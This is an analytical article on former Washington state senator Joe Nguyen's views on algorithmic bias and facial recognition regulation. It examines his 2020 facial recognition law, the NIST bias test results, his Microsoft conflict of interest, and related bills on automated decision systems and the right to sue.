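# Joe Nguyen's views on regulating AI and algorithmic bias

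## Nguyen's career and his argument from technical experience

Joe Nguyen (also spelled Nguyễn) is a former Democratic state senator from Washington who became known for legislation on facial recognition and artificial intelligence. He sponsored the state's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition (software that identifies or tracks people by their faces) and the 2024 law that created its AI task force, an advisory body on possible AI rules. For about four of his six years in the Senate, he also worked at Microsoft, which develops facial recognition software. Nguyen presents his time in the industry as a qualification for regulating it, while his critics call that experience a conflict of interest.

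Nguyen took degrees in finance and humanities at Seattle University and began as an investment analyst at UBS. He then worked for Expedia before joining Microsoft, where he stayed from 2013 to 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI State-Law Champ's Influence Grows With Political Adaptation* (August 2024). The Washington Secretary of State's *November 6, 2018 General Election Results* record his first victory, with 40,516 votes (58.29 percent) to 28,996 for Shannon Braddock, also a Democrat. He was the first Vietnamese American in the state Senate. He ran for King County executive in 2021 and lost, and in 2023 he became chair of the Senate's Environment, Energy and Technology Committee.

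Nguyen left the state Senate to run the Washington State Department of Commerce, the state's economic development agency, which announced his first day in *Former state senator Joe Nguyễn hits the ground running at Commerce Department*. He started in January 2025, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Nguyen to head Seattle Chamber* (2025), and stayed a year. The Seattle Metro Chamber, a business advocacy group with 2,500 members, announced in *Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce Announces Joe Nguyen as New President* (2025) that he would start his present job as its president at the end of January 2026.

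Nguyen's views on algorithms are scattered across committee hearings, press releases, interviews, social media posts and events such as the one in TVW's *Legislative News Conference on Consumer Data Privacy and Facial Recognition Legislation* (2020), where he and other legislators presented that year's bills. His signed opinion articles are about other subjects. He called for higher taxes on the very rich in *The Short Legislative Session Should Not Stop Us from Taxing the Rich* (2020) and praised San Francisco's mayor in *San Francisco is delivering, while Seattle is still deliberating* (2026). An article by Nguyễn and Kurtenbach (2026) against a state bill on data centres comes closest to technology regulation, but it focuses on electricity and growth. Much of what Nguyen has said about bias is blunt because he was trying to get a bill passed when he said it.

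### Automated decisions and bias

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a job or early release from prison. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, gave an example in early 2020 while describing a bill on AI profiling. A convenience store has security cameras with software that supposedly detects shoppers' moods. The software alerts the clerk that one customer looks fearful and angry, and the owner, afraid of shoplifting, throws the customer out on that basis.

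Now suppose 1,000 honest shoppers from each of two ethnic groups pass the camera in a month, and the software wrongly flags 20 from one group and 80 from the other. An honest shopper in the second group runs four times the risk of a false accusation, even though a shopkeeper might find the overall rate of false alarms, 100 in 2,000 or 5 percent, tolerable. This is algorithmic bias, in which an automated system errs more often about some groups than others, or treats them worse. Nguyen has called this "automated bias". In a post included in *Joe Nguyen*, the University of Pittsburgh's collection of his social media posts, he called for regulation and accountability measures "to root out bias in tech".

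### The argument from experience

Nguyen traces his rise as a lawmaker on AI to a meeting about ferries. He told Bloomberg Law that senators and staff were struggling to balance ferry funding against the number of trips when he asked to take over a computer, and that five minutes later he had a working spreadsheet model. Steve Hobbs, who chaired the discussion, doesn't remember the details clearly but recalls that Nguyen stood out "technology-wise".

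Drawing on such experience, Nguyen argues roughly that he can write better rules for the technology because he understands it and most legislators do not. This summary is a reconstruction from remarks made years apart. He made the point mildly in a 2024 interview, GeekWire's *How this state senator uses AI to augment his staff*, where he called the facial recognition bill the most contentious he had ever handled. He said drafting it "wasn't actually that hard" and that the hard part was explaining why the state needed a careful policy that would not ban technology "on accident". He put it more strongly in May 2025, when he recalled articles that asked whether anyone could trust a "tech guy" to regulate facial recognition. He told GeekWire that he was "literally the only person" in the Legislature who knew how to define it.

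That is hard to believe if taken literally. Senator Reuven Carlyle was the main sponsor of a privacy bill with its own facial recognition rules, and Norma Smith, a Republican representative, had a bill to stop AI systems from tracking traits such as gender or ethnicity in public places. But the exaggeration includes a sensible point, because definitions determine what a law covers. WIRED's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020) reported that TechNet, a technology lobbying group, asked legislators to exempt apps that people use on their own devices, such as photo editors. A legislator who knows how many ordinary products analyse faces is less likely to outlaw one of them by mistake. A legislature with no such member has to learn this from lobbyists, which is probably the best argument for having a member from the industry.

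GeekWire reported that Nguyen's data engineering at Microsoft included work on compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Such work means tracing where a company keeps personal data and whether it can produce or delete them on request. It is good preparation for writing a privacy bill, but less useful for judging whether a face-matching program fails more often on dark skin. According to a GeekWire profile (2024), he approached legislation like a program manager when he was a new senator, breaking the path from bill to law into 153 steps and marking the points where bills tend to fail. He told Bloomberg Law that he had no special skills "except for Excel and PowerPoint". Even if he was being modest, that is very different from being the only person in the building who could define the technology.

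Nguyen's own account also weakens his argument that technical knowledge leads to better rules. If the drafting was easy, the bill lacked trust rather than technical skill, and his background helped to supply that trust. Carlyle, who asked him to work on the privacy bill, told Bloomberg Law that as a Vietnamese American with a technology background he had "enormous credibility". Colleagues who cannot check a technical claim themselves have to rely on the person making it, so the stronger Nguyen's claim that nobody else understood the subject, the more it matters whether he was independent.

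### Experience outside technology

Nguyen draws authority from his family's history as well as his work at Microsoft. His father served in the South Vietnamese Navy and fled in 1975. His mother and elder sister escaped by boat four years later, and the US Coast Guard picked them up off Japan. He kept a picture of the boat in his office in Olympia, the state capital, and said he looked at it when people asked whether being a legislator was hard. In Cascadia Underground's *UpZones #21*, a podcast from his first campaign, he credited an open refugee policy and generous social services for his family's success. He told Jason Cruz of Northwest Asian Weekly that government has the power to help people but could also do "a lot of harm".

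In 2017, a King County sheriff's deputy shot and killed Tommy Le, a young Vietnamese American, in Burien, near where Nguyen grew up. In *Remembering Tommy Le* (2021), Nguyen wrote that Le died the day before his high school graduation and was holding a pen, not a knife. Nguyen joined the county's Community Advisory Committee for Law Enforcement Oversight in 2017. Seattle University's *Finding the Road to Service* (2025) says this experience prompted his decision to run for office. Seattle Weekly reported at the time that an October 2018 gathering for Le's family was also a fundraiser and rally for Nguyen's campaign.

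This part of Nguyen's biography bears on algorithmic bias in a way that his years at Microsoft do not. An algorithm's errors can do harm when people act on them, and Nguyen had seen what can follow when an armed officer misreads what is in a man's hand. That gives him reason to take such mistakes seriously, though people with the same reason can still disagree about the remedy.

### The conflict of interest

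In January 2020 Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's senior director of public policy, spoke at a Senate hearing in support of a bill on government use of facial recognition. Nguyen, the bill's main sponsor and also a Microsoft employee, was among the legislators at the hearing. WIRED reported that the facial recognition provisions of that bill and the wider privacy bill mostly matched suggestions Microsoft had published in 2018. Criticism became harsher after the governor signed the facial recognition bill. OneZero published *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law*, and Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* repeated the charge. A bill's sponsor does not necessarily draft it, but Nguyen said in a post that he was "proud to have written" this one.

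Bloomberg Law found that Nguyen's views lined up with Microsoft's on significant issues while he worked there and afterwards. The privacy bill he worked on with Carlyle left enforcement to the state attorney general, as technology companies preferred, and gave residents no right to sue. On facial recognition, Microsoft backed his conditions on government use, while the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, wanted a ban. In 2023, a year after he left Microsoft, Nguyen spoke to Connecticut legislators about AI. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, said a Microsoft government affairs director had suggested him. Nguyen said he could not recall meeting the director.

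According to his financial disclosures, Nguyen still held up to $29,999 of Microsoft stock in 2024. Early in his career he made a point of refusing corporate donations, but in 2023 Microsoft, the Entertainment Software Association and a lobbyist with ties to Amazon each gave him $1,000, close to the limit of $1,200 per four-year term. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission lists $42,750 from businesses and $55,800 from political action committees among the $164,459 he raised for a later winning campaign. Those categories cover every industry, so they do not show how much came from technology firms.

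The stock and the donations seem to me a weaker part of the case than Nguyen's salary. If a state law had moved Microsoft's share price by a full 1 percent, he would have gained or lost about $300. He explained his decision to take corporate money by telling Bloomberg Law that refusing it had worked to his "detriment", because colleagues who accepted such donations thought he was not a team player. Washington's legislature is part-time, and many of its members need a second income. "I'd love to not have to work at Microsoft," he told WIRED, but he had three children and a mortgage. He was fairly describing how the state pays its legislators, but he was also admitting that he depended on the company.

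Nguyen also told WIRED that his interest in the subject came from worry about misuse of facial recognition, not from his day job, and that he was "putting more regulation and oversight over the tech industry". But GeekWire reported in 2020 that Microsoft, his employer, had been pressing for AI laws for months, and that sceptics thought it wanted to keep them from becoming too onerous. Sponsoring new rules could therefore also please the company. Most of the new rules did not fall on the industry. OneZero complained that the law neither limited sales to police nor held companies responsible for what their algorithms produce, though it conceded that firms selling to government would have to open their software to independent testing.

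Nguyen also pointed out that his bill would need many votes besides his own. Washington Senate Democrats' *Senate passes Nguyen bill to regulate facial recognition technology* (2020) records a Senate vote of 30 to 18, so his own vote did not change the result. His influence as sponsor came earlier, in choosing what the bill said, and his colleagues trusted him to do that.

Nguyen denies that Microsoft had undue influence over him and says he never discussed legislative business with his employers. His best defence may be that he criticised the industry while it was paying him, which an employee under instructions would be unlikely to do. In the press release on that vote, he said that companies making facial recognition "don't care about the moral implications involved" and "care about profit". He made much the same charge on the Senate floor, according to Security Today's *Washington State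 Senate Adopts Legislation To Regulate Facial Recognition Statewide* (2020).

The agreement also has other explanations, including that many of his constituents work for technology companies. He told Bloomberg Law that he did not oppose the right to sue but saw no point in backing it when the companies were against it. By that account, he was not taking orders from the companies, but their opposition was enough to keep him from supporting it. He did have a conflict of interest, because he owed a duty to the public while drawing pay from a company with a stake in his bills, but there is no proof that it changed his votes.

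As head of the chamber, Nguyen is now openly a paid advocate for business, which matters when weighing what he says about regulation. He told GeekWire in 2026 that technology is "simultaneously vilified but also asked to be the giver of all the things".

### What technical knowledge can settle

The shop camera example helps show what Nguyen's experience can and cannot establish. An engineer can discover that the software wrongly flags 8 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other, and can warn that the overall figure of 5 percent hides the gap. The engineer can also predict that requiring a higher score for an alarm will lead to fewer false alarms in both groups but more missed thieves. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could even out the false alarms, but the software would then treat two customers with the same score differently because of their ethnicity.

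Those calculations can't settle which arrangement is fair, how large a gap the law should allow, or whether a shop may eject people on a machine's guess at all. People who have never written code can have sound views on these questions, including a customer who has been ejected. Nguyen partly conceded this in his 2024 interview when he said that society needs a "social contract" to decide "what is off limits", which is a job for the public rather than program managers.

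At the January 2020 hearing, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington said Nguyen's bill ignored the interests of marginalised communities. Nguyen answered that he had met many of their representatives. Lee replied that respecting those communities would mean pausing facial recognition until the public could say whether it wanted the technology used at all.

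## Bias in facial recognition and the choice between rules and a ban

Nguyen and Lee were arguing about Senate Bill 6280. Lee wanted a moratorium, a halt on a technology until stated conditions are met. Nguyen made his fullest statements on algorithmic bias while promoting the bill, and most are only a sentence or two long.

After the Senate passed the bill, he told Washington Senate Democrats that the state had to "hold these companies accountable". He had earlier accused them of caring about profit and not morals. He added that public agencies should not go on using the technology "without any regulatory checks or balances". He wanted to make the technology "more equitable for everyone" and to "find ways to root out that bias". According to Biometric Update's *U.S. lawmakers hold third facial recognition hearing*, he also meant the bill to protect communities that technology and other things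 had disproportionately harmed.

In these remarks Nguyen treats bias as a fault in a useful product, one that engineers can fix if they are required to. He did not say which errors he meant or how large they were. Good evidence on both had come out about four weeks before the January hearing.

### The federal tests of 2019

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face-matching software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million visa, immigration, border and police photographs of 8.49 million people. The software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score reaches a cut-off. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures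 of the same person.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. On American police photographs, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had more false positives than men, though this difference was smaller than the differences by race. Children and old people had more than the middle-aged.

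Police usually compare one face with a whole database, while a passport check compares a traveller with a single photo. When NIST tested database searches against 1.6 million mugshots, it reported more false positives for African American women. But the algorithms with the most even error rates were also among the most accurate, and a few had no detectable gap. Debra Entenman, a Democratic representative who sponsored a moratorium bill, wrote in Washington House Democrats' *Facial Recognition Moratorium* that many apps were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour. That range applied to false positives in one-to-one matching, the kind used in passport checks, and the gap varied widely by product.

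Some police searches have no similarity cut-off. The software returns, say, the 50 most similar faces whether or not the suspect is in the database, and a detective chooses among them. Grother and colleagues pointed out that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate don't matter in these searches, because every search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong candidates. The detective's judgment, which tests of the software can't measure, matters instead.

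NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, shows that large gaps between demographic groups remain in some products. One algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as East European women. With another, no group's false match rate was more than about three times that of East European women.

### What the law requires

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) took effect in July 2021 and applies only to government. It defines a facial recognition service as technology that analyses facial features and that an agency uses to identify people, verify who they are or track them persistently.

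An agency that wants to use a facial recognition service must first file a notice of intent, stating its purpose, with the city or county council or, if it is a state agency, with the state's Technology Services Board. It doesn't need approval to proceed. It then writes a public accountability report on what the product can do, what data it uses, which decisions it will support, who may operate it and how it might affect civil rights and marginalised communities. The agency must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings before finalising the report, and must publish it at least 90 days before using the service. If the agency wants to use the service for a new purpose, it must consult the public again. An agency with a contract already in force could wait until renewal to meet these requirements.

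The report must also give the false-match rate and explain how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1 percent. The law does not specify whether this means 1 percent overall or in each group. Suppose an agency runs 9,500 searches on people from one group, with a false-match rate of 0.02 percent, and 500 on people from another, with a rate of 2 percent. It can expect about two false matches in the larger group and ten in the smaller, for an overall rate of about 0.12 percent. That is well under the threshold, even though people in the smaller group face a hundred times the risk of a false match.

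If a facial recognition service will help decide matters such as housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice, the agency must test it in working conditions before deploying it. Those decisions also need meaningful human review, which is a check by a trained person with the authority to change the outcome. Everyone who operates a facial recognition service must have periodic training in its limits and in how to act on its results.

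The agency must also require its vendor to provide a technical interface that lets outsiders test the product for accuracy and for "unfair performance differences" by race, skin tone, sex, age or disability. If independent tests reveal a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it.

An agency needs a warrant to follow a particular person through public places over time or to identify people live. It also needs one for "persistent tracking", which means following an unnamed person while either keeping the facial data for more than 48 hours or linking the data to information that could identify the person. It doesn't need a warrant in "exigent circumstances", an emergency exception that the law doesn't define. To find a missing person or identify a dead one, it may instead get a court order, which a judge can grant without hearing the other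 side if the information is likely to be relevant.

Washington's warrant requirement for facial recognition does not cover a single search using a stored picture, although GeekWire and Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* both reported that police would need a warrant to use the technology in investigations. Police may not rely on a match alone for probable cause, the level of suspicion that justifies an arrest, and they may not run a sketch through the software. If they use the software on a criminal defendant, they must disclose this before trial.

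The law exempts federally mandated systems, identity checks run with federal agencies at airports and seaports, and the Department of Licensing's matching system. The enacted text has no section on enforcement. It sets no penalty, creates no right to sue and puts no official in charge of compliance, although Bloomberg Law reported that the attorney general alone would enforce the measure.

### The votes and the veto

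The Senate first passed the bill 30 to 18, and the House then passed a much stricter version 63 to 33. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) summarises the House version, which would have barred agencies from using a facial recognition service until a council adopted the accountability report. Agencies already using one would have had to stop until they complied. People injured by a violation could have sued, and private companies would also have faced rules.

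The Senate rejected these changes. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Synopsis as Enacted* (2020), the two chambers eventually passed a compromise by 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. Each chamber had passed its own version with more support.

The compromise kept a 21-member task force to study the technology, with eight seats for groups representing communities that surveillance had historically affected. Governor Jay Inslee signed the law on March 31, 2020, but vetoed the task force because the Legislature had not funded it.

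### Nguyen's descriptions of the law

The law allows an agency to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance with a warrant or in an emergency. But in a release that quoted Nguyen at the signing, Washington Senate Democrats said the law "prohibits the use of facial recognition technology for ongoing surveillance" and limits it to gathering evidence of serious crimes under a warrant. Legislators had already removed the restriction to serious crimes, which was in the bill in January.

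They had also loosened the emergency exception. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) describes a version in which the head of an agency had to find an imminent danger of death or serious injury, approve the surveillance in writing and get a warrant within 48 hours. The enacted law has none of these conditions, but it requires a warrant for live identification, which the January version did not.

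Nguyen told GeekWire that he knew of no other jurisdiction that required a company "to expose their underlying data" so that the state could test it for accuracy. But the law explicitly does not require vendors to disclose proprietary data, and it lets them choose the interface for testing. It requires only testers to share data. If they find a problem, they must give the vendor their data and methods in enough detail to reproduce the result. Outsiders can still measure error rates through an interface, which would be a real gain, but finding out why a product fails on certain faces may well require the data that the vendor can keep.

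The law partly fulfills Nguyen's promise to hold companies accountable. Vendors must disclose complaints of bias to an agency that wants to buy from them, and must act on bad test results. But nobody has to conduct an independent test, a vendor's plan to fix the bias does not have to succeed, and there is no penalty for failing to act. A tougher House version in 2019 would have required companies to certify before deployment that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. WIRED reported that Microsoft opposed that version, and the bill failed.

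### Protesters and kidnappers

Nguyen described his bill to WIRED as a way to prevent harmful uses of facial recognition, such as tracking protesters, while allowing good ones, such as finding a kidnapper.

Suppose police film a lawful march of 2,000 people and want a list of names. They would need a warrant or an emergency to match the faces live. Even then, they could not single people out for their political views or for attending a lawful event, or use the software to create a record of anyone's exercise of free speech. These prohibitions have no exceptions, whereas the January bill would have allowed such a record where there was reasonable suspicion of a serious crime.

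The protection is weaker if someone at the march breaks a window. A detective can run a still of that person's face against jail photographs without a warrant, because this is a single search of a stored image in connection with a crime. The detective might also run the faces of people standing nearby to identify possible witnesses. The results would place named people at a political event, and it is unclear whether those results would count as a forbidden record. Even if they did, the law would give those people no right to sue.

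Suppose a petrol station camera has recorded a man with a missing child. Police can immediately compare his face with their database, but they need other evidence before arresting anyone it matches. They can scan live cameras for him without a warrant if the emergency exception applies, as it probably would in the first hours. A court order would also let them look for the child, but not pursue the man for any other purpose. A police department that had never bought the software could not get it in time, because the 90-day notice has no emergency exception. In both cases, the law does roughly what Nguyen wanted, at least when agencies obey it.

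### The case for rules and the case for a moratorium

Nguyen argued for the bill because agencies were already using facial recognition with few rules. "We can't afford to stand pat and do nothing," he said after the Senate vote. The lack of rules was just as much a reason to pass Entenman's moratorium, which would have stopped government agencies and private companies from using the technology for three years. Nguyen's bill had a practical advantage, because a moratorium had already failed in 2019 and a legislator who expected it to fail again had reason to take the rules he could get.

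The ACLU of Washington replied that weak rules could be worse than delay because they "threaten to legitimize the infrastructural expansion" of the technology. It also complained that agencies could use facial recognition while they were still writing their reports. That was true of existing contracts, but agencies have to finish their reports before they use new systems. One complaint at the January hearing was that the reporting requirements would deter the use of certain technology, which suggests that the requirements would have a practical effect.

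Nguyen also assumes that testing can find and reduce bias. The 2019 results support him, since a buyer who knows the error rates can choose a product whose rates vary less between groups. Biometric Update reported his view that problems found in Washington would then be fixed for all Americans, which is plausible if a vendor sells the same software everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* compared successive versions of leading products from 2018 to 2026 and found that some had become much less biased, while others had not improved or had got worse.

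Human review may not catch the errors that remain. The ACLU warned that people tend to defer to a computer's output. The Federation of American Scientists said that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, which a reviewer may be unable to correct. The federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches in the United States by March 2026. Most of those arrested were Black.

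The ACLU's deeper objection applies even to perfectly accurate face surveillance, which academics it cited had called "the perfect tool for oppression". ACLU of Washington's *PASS HB 2856 Face Surveillance Moratorium* (2020) argued that people might avoid protests and places of worship if they thought the government could identify them there, and that the communities the government had watched in the past would suffer most. Nguyen's talk of rooting out bias doesn't answer this objection, because unbiased software could still identify every worshipper at a mosque. His law partly answers it by banning the targeting of people for their religion or politics.

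Nguyen's remaining premise is that some uses of facial recognition are good. The law's findings mention missing children and murdered indigenous women, and opponents at a House hearing who compared the technology to plutonium conceded that it had "limited beneficial uses". A three-year halt would have done harm if it covered searches for missing people, but legislators could have banned everything except those searches. The good uses justify an exception to a ban, and Nguyen needed a further argument for letting agencies use the technology for general police work or for decisions about housing and food.

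### Who speaks for the communities

At the January hearing, Nguyen in effect claimed to know what marginalised groups wanted, while Lee wanted them to decide for themselves. The public record favours Lee, since only Nguyen and representatives of Microsoft testified for the bill at that Senate hearing and at the House hearing in February. The opponents in the House included the ACLU, public defenders and the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group. Nguyen may well have heard other views in private.

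A deal was possible with some supporters of a moratorium. Entenman and Representative Ryu, who had both sponsored the 2019 moratorium bill, signed committee reports recommending the House version, which contained the council approval and the right to sue that the final law lacks. Entenman praised its "strong moral guardrails", according to Identity Week's *Washington state's House and Senate debating face recognition regulation bill*. The ACLU still opposed it, so stricter rules would not have satisfied everyone.

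The veto then removed the part of the law that came closest to meeting Lee's demand. In the ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, Lee again asked for a moratorium on facial recognition so that communities could decide "if it should be used at all". Residents can comment on an agency's plan at the three meetings the law requires, but they cannot stop it.

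### The police chiefs' objection

The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed the bill for the opposite reason. According to WIRED, the association argued that nobody has an expectation of privacy in public, so police should not need a warrant to use facial recognition there. Motorola, which sells facial recognition systems, also called the warrant rule too onerous.

The chiefs' argument is reasonable for an officer who recognises a face in the street, but much less convincing for software that can follow one person across hundreds of cameras and through months of recordings, which no police force has the staff to do by eye. The law largely reflects this difference by requiring a warrant for tracking but not for a single search.

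The chiefs have a better case against requiring a warrant for live identification, since an officer who spots a wanted man doesn't need a judge's permission to recognise him. But an officer remembers a few dozen faces, while the software may be comparing each passer-by with more than a million. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one of the best systems, searching 1.6 million mugshots using good photographs, wrongly identified about one in 300 people who were not in the database. At that rate, a camera that checked 10,000 innocent people a day would flag about 33.

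## Accountability for automated decisions and who may enforce it

Senator Bob Hasegawa, a Democrat, spent several years trying to set one body of rules for all the software that helps Washington's agencies make decisions about people, most of which does not use facial recognition. Nguyen's part in that effort was small. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5527* (2020) lists him as one of three co-sponsors of Hasegawa's 2019 bill. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2021) and *Senate Bill Report SB 5356* (2023) do not list him as a sponsor of the 2021 and 2023 bills. By 2023, though, he chaired the committee that heard that year's bill.

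### What Hasegawa's bills required

The bill Nguyen co-sponsored would have barred agencies from letting software make any decision that affected a person's constitutional or legal rights. For other decisions, an agency would have had to write an algorithmic accountability report, which the state's chief privacy officer could reject. Nguyen's facial recognition law later required a similar report but did not let the officer reject it. Under the bill, people would have had notice that a system was in use and could have appealed to a human with the power to reverse the result. The bill would also have extended the state's anti-discrimination law to automated systems, but it died in committee.

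It defined an automated decision system as any algorithm that uses data analytics "to make or support government decisions". Read literally, that would cover a spreadsheet like the one Nguyen built for the ferries, if an agency relied on it. The 2021 bill had a similar problem. Witnesses from the police chiefs' association and the Internet Association, a trade group, took no position on the bill but asked what it covered, citing examples such as DNA analysis, red light cameras and the use of years of service in job screening.

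The 2021 bill added yearly audits and a public inventory of every system in use. It would also have postponed the rules in Nguyen's facial recognition law by five years, to July 2026. When the bill came back in 2022, the Association of Washington Cities (2022) opposed it because it would take staff time, require unfunded reports and increase exposure to lawsuits.

Hasegawa then weakened his proposal. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5356* (2023) applied only to state agencies and replaced the ban on automated decisions about people's rights with a right of appeal. Agencies would have had until January 2026 to report on each system they already used, and would have had to switch off any system for which they missed the deadline without an extension. High-risk systems would have needed an independent evaluation of accuracy and bias, and a new review board would have had to approve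 the report on any system adopted after the deadline. Agencies would also have had to audit their systems every year for uneven effects on different groups.

Under one provision, if an agency's files held only a vendor's statement that someone had examined a system for bias, the agency could report only that the vendor said so. Vendors would also have had to open their systems, and the data used to develop them, to independent testers, who could publish their findings but not trade secrets. This requirement resembles Nguyen's description of his own 2020 law to GeekWire, although his law lets vendors keep their data.

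### The 2023 hearing

Nguyen's committee heard the bill on February 15, 2023. The fullest account is The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023), by Jon Pincus, a former Microsoft manager who testified for the bill. Pincus counted 790 people and organisations signed in for the bill and 19 against. Signing in takes little effort and advocacy groups can urge their members to do it, so the count is better evidence of organised support than of public opinion.

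The 19 included the governor's office, the state's information technology agency and two technology lobbying groups, TechNet and the Washington Technology Industry Association. None of them testified, according to the staff report. A year earlier, Sherri Sheridan of the governor's office had spoken against the previous version, warning that it could put at risk systems the state depends on.

Anne Paxton of the Unemployment Law Project, which helps people with benefit claims, told the committee that Michigan's automated unemployment system, MIDAS, had falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud. Many were accused after failing to answer notices that they never received or did not realise they had to answer. Paxton said Washington used the same vendor, and that more than 100,000 people in the state had received overpayment notices after not answering questionnaires from its system.

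The Michigan case is an example of unaccountable software, though not necessarily of algorithmic bias, since Paxton's figures do not show that the system treated one group worse than another. Hasegawa's bill would have helped in some ways, by letting workers accused of fraud appeal and requiring the agency to suspend the decision at once and have a person review it within 20 days. But the right to appeal would have done little for workers who never saw the letter. The yearly audits were supposed to look for differences between groups, so a system that wrongly accused every group at the same rate might have passed. The accountability report would have been the better safeguard, because the agency would have had to disclose known errors and what it had done about them.

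The bill's cost counted against it. Pincus told the committee that the estimate for the first two years had risen from $8.5 million for the 2021 version to $23 million. Even the higher figure was incomplete, since Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2023) lists the fiscal note, the official cost estimate, as partial. Pincus argued that the rise was a reason to hurry, because agencies were adding untested software that someone would eventually have to check. In 2021 he had served on a state work group that examined a Department of Corrections system affecting tens of thousands of people and found that nobody had adequately tested or monitored it for bias. The group's members, including agency officials, agreed on the general direction of reform but not on the wording of Hasegawa's bill, and the state's chief privacy officer, who had run the group, testified against the 2022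 version.

Before the 2023 hearing, Hasegawa drafted a substitute that he called "only a shell of the original bill". The governor's office did not respond, so he never offered it. He asked the committee to advance the bill anyway and keep the discussion going.

Nguyen's committee did not act on the bill by the deadline for committee votes two days later. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the Legislature carried the bill over to its 2024 session, where it did not advance. Neither the staff report nor Pincus's account records any remark by Nguyen at the hearing. Pincus thanked him for scheduling it, after predicting that he and his committee might "kick the can down the road". Nguyen's reasons remain unknown. He may have disliked the bill, or he may have liked it but expected the governor to veto it.

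### The right to sue

All three of Hasegawa's bills give people a private right of action, meaning they can sue an agency that broke the rules and injured them. The usual alternative is to leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

Suppose a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects 300 applicants in a year. If only the attorney general can enforce the law, those applicants can complain and hope the office takes the case. If they can sue for a court order, a single applicant may be able to force the landlord to fix the software. If the law also awards each applicant $1,000, the landlord owes $300,000, and lawyers have a reason to look for similar cases. Companies fear this last arrangement most, which is why it deters violations. Hasegawa's 2019 bill offered only court orders, while the 2023 version added attorneys' fees and the remedies available under the anti-discrimination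 law.

In 2019, Nguyen backed a limited right to sue the government, but the privacy bill he worked on with Senator Carlyle, the Washington Privacy Act, left enforcement against companies to the attorney general alone. Bloomberg Law reported that Carlyle introduced the bill in 2019 after meeting Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and that Nguyen's involvement would help Carlyle counter criticism from the left.

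The 2020 version, Senate Bill 6281, was partly about automated decisions. According to the law firm Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020), the bill would have let people tell companies to stop using their data for profiling that led to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. They could also have seen, corrected and in many cases deleted the data. The Senate passed a version that the attorney general would enforce, while the House version let consumers sue. Orrick identified this disagreement as the main reason the bill failed.

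This is the background to Nguyen's remark that he did not oppose lawsuits but saw no point in backing them when technology companies were against them. He was only half right about what could pass. The companies could help block a bill that allowed lawsuits, but the House blocked one that did not, so giving up the right to sue did not get Nguyen a privacy law.

Other states adopted the approach. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, which tracks such legislation, told Bloomberg Law that Virginia's 2021 privacy law was "clearly modeled on the Washington Privacy Act" and that at least 17 state laws could be traced back to the Washington bill. These laws gave millions of people some rights over their data, which supporters could call a success. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the US PIRG Education Fund gave Virginia's law an F. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy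 director, said it "baked into law the status quo", in which companies can do as they like if they disclose it in their privacy policies.

Fitzgerald's criticism extends beyond enforcement. A right to sue adds little to a law that permits whatever a company discloses, because there will be few violations. Nguyen's concession matters more when a bill imposes strong duties, as Hasegawa's did.

### Nguyen's advice to Connecticut

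In autumn 2023, Nguyen spoke to Connecticut lawmakers who were working to limit private companies' use of automated decisions in housing, finance and other fields. James Maroney, the state senator leading the work, oversaw a group that was supposed to promote businesses' use of AI as well as regulate it, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. Maroney told Bloomberg Law that Jay Summerson, a Microsoft director, had suggested inviting Nguyen.

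Nguyen told the legislators that AI was neither "good nor bad", adding, "It's how it's used, right?" That fits a general-purpose tool such as a chatbot, which can draft either a tenant's complaint or a landlord's threat, but it fits software that makes decisions about people less well. A screening program that wrongly rejects one ethnic group four times as often as another will do so even for a conscientious landlord, unless the landlord finds out. Nguyen had recognised this in 2020, when he wanted makers of facial recognition software to find and remove the bias in their products.

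Nguyen also warned against rules that stifle innovation. He said Microsoft and Amazon were in his "backyard" and brought "billions of dollars in investments" and "high paying jobs". Bloomberg Law noted that industry lobbyists often make the same argument. Washington could lose jobs and investment if the companies left or invested elsewhere, but their size is not evidence that an accountability report or a bias test would drive them away. Nguyen's reported remarks do not identify a rule that would.

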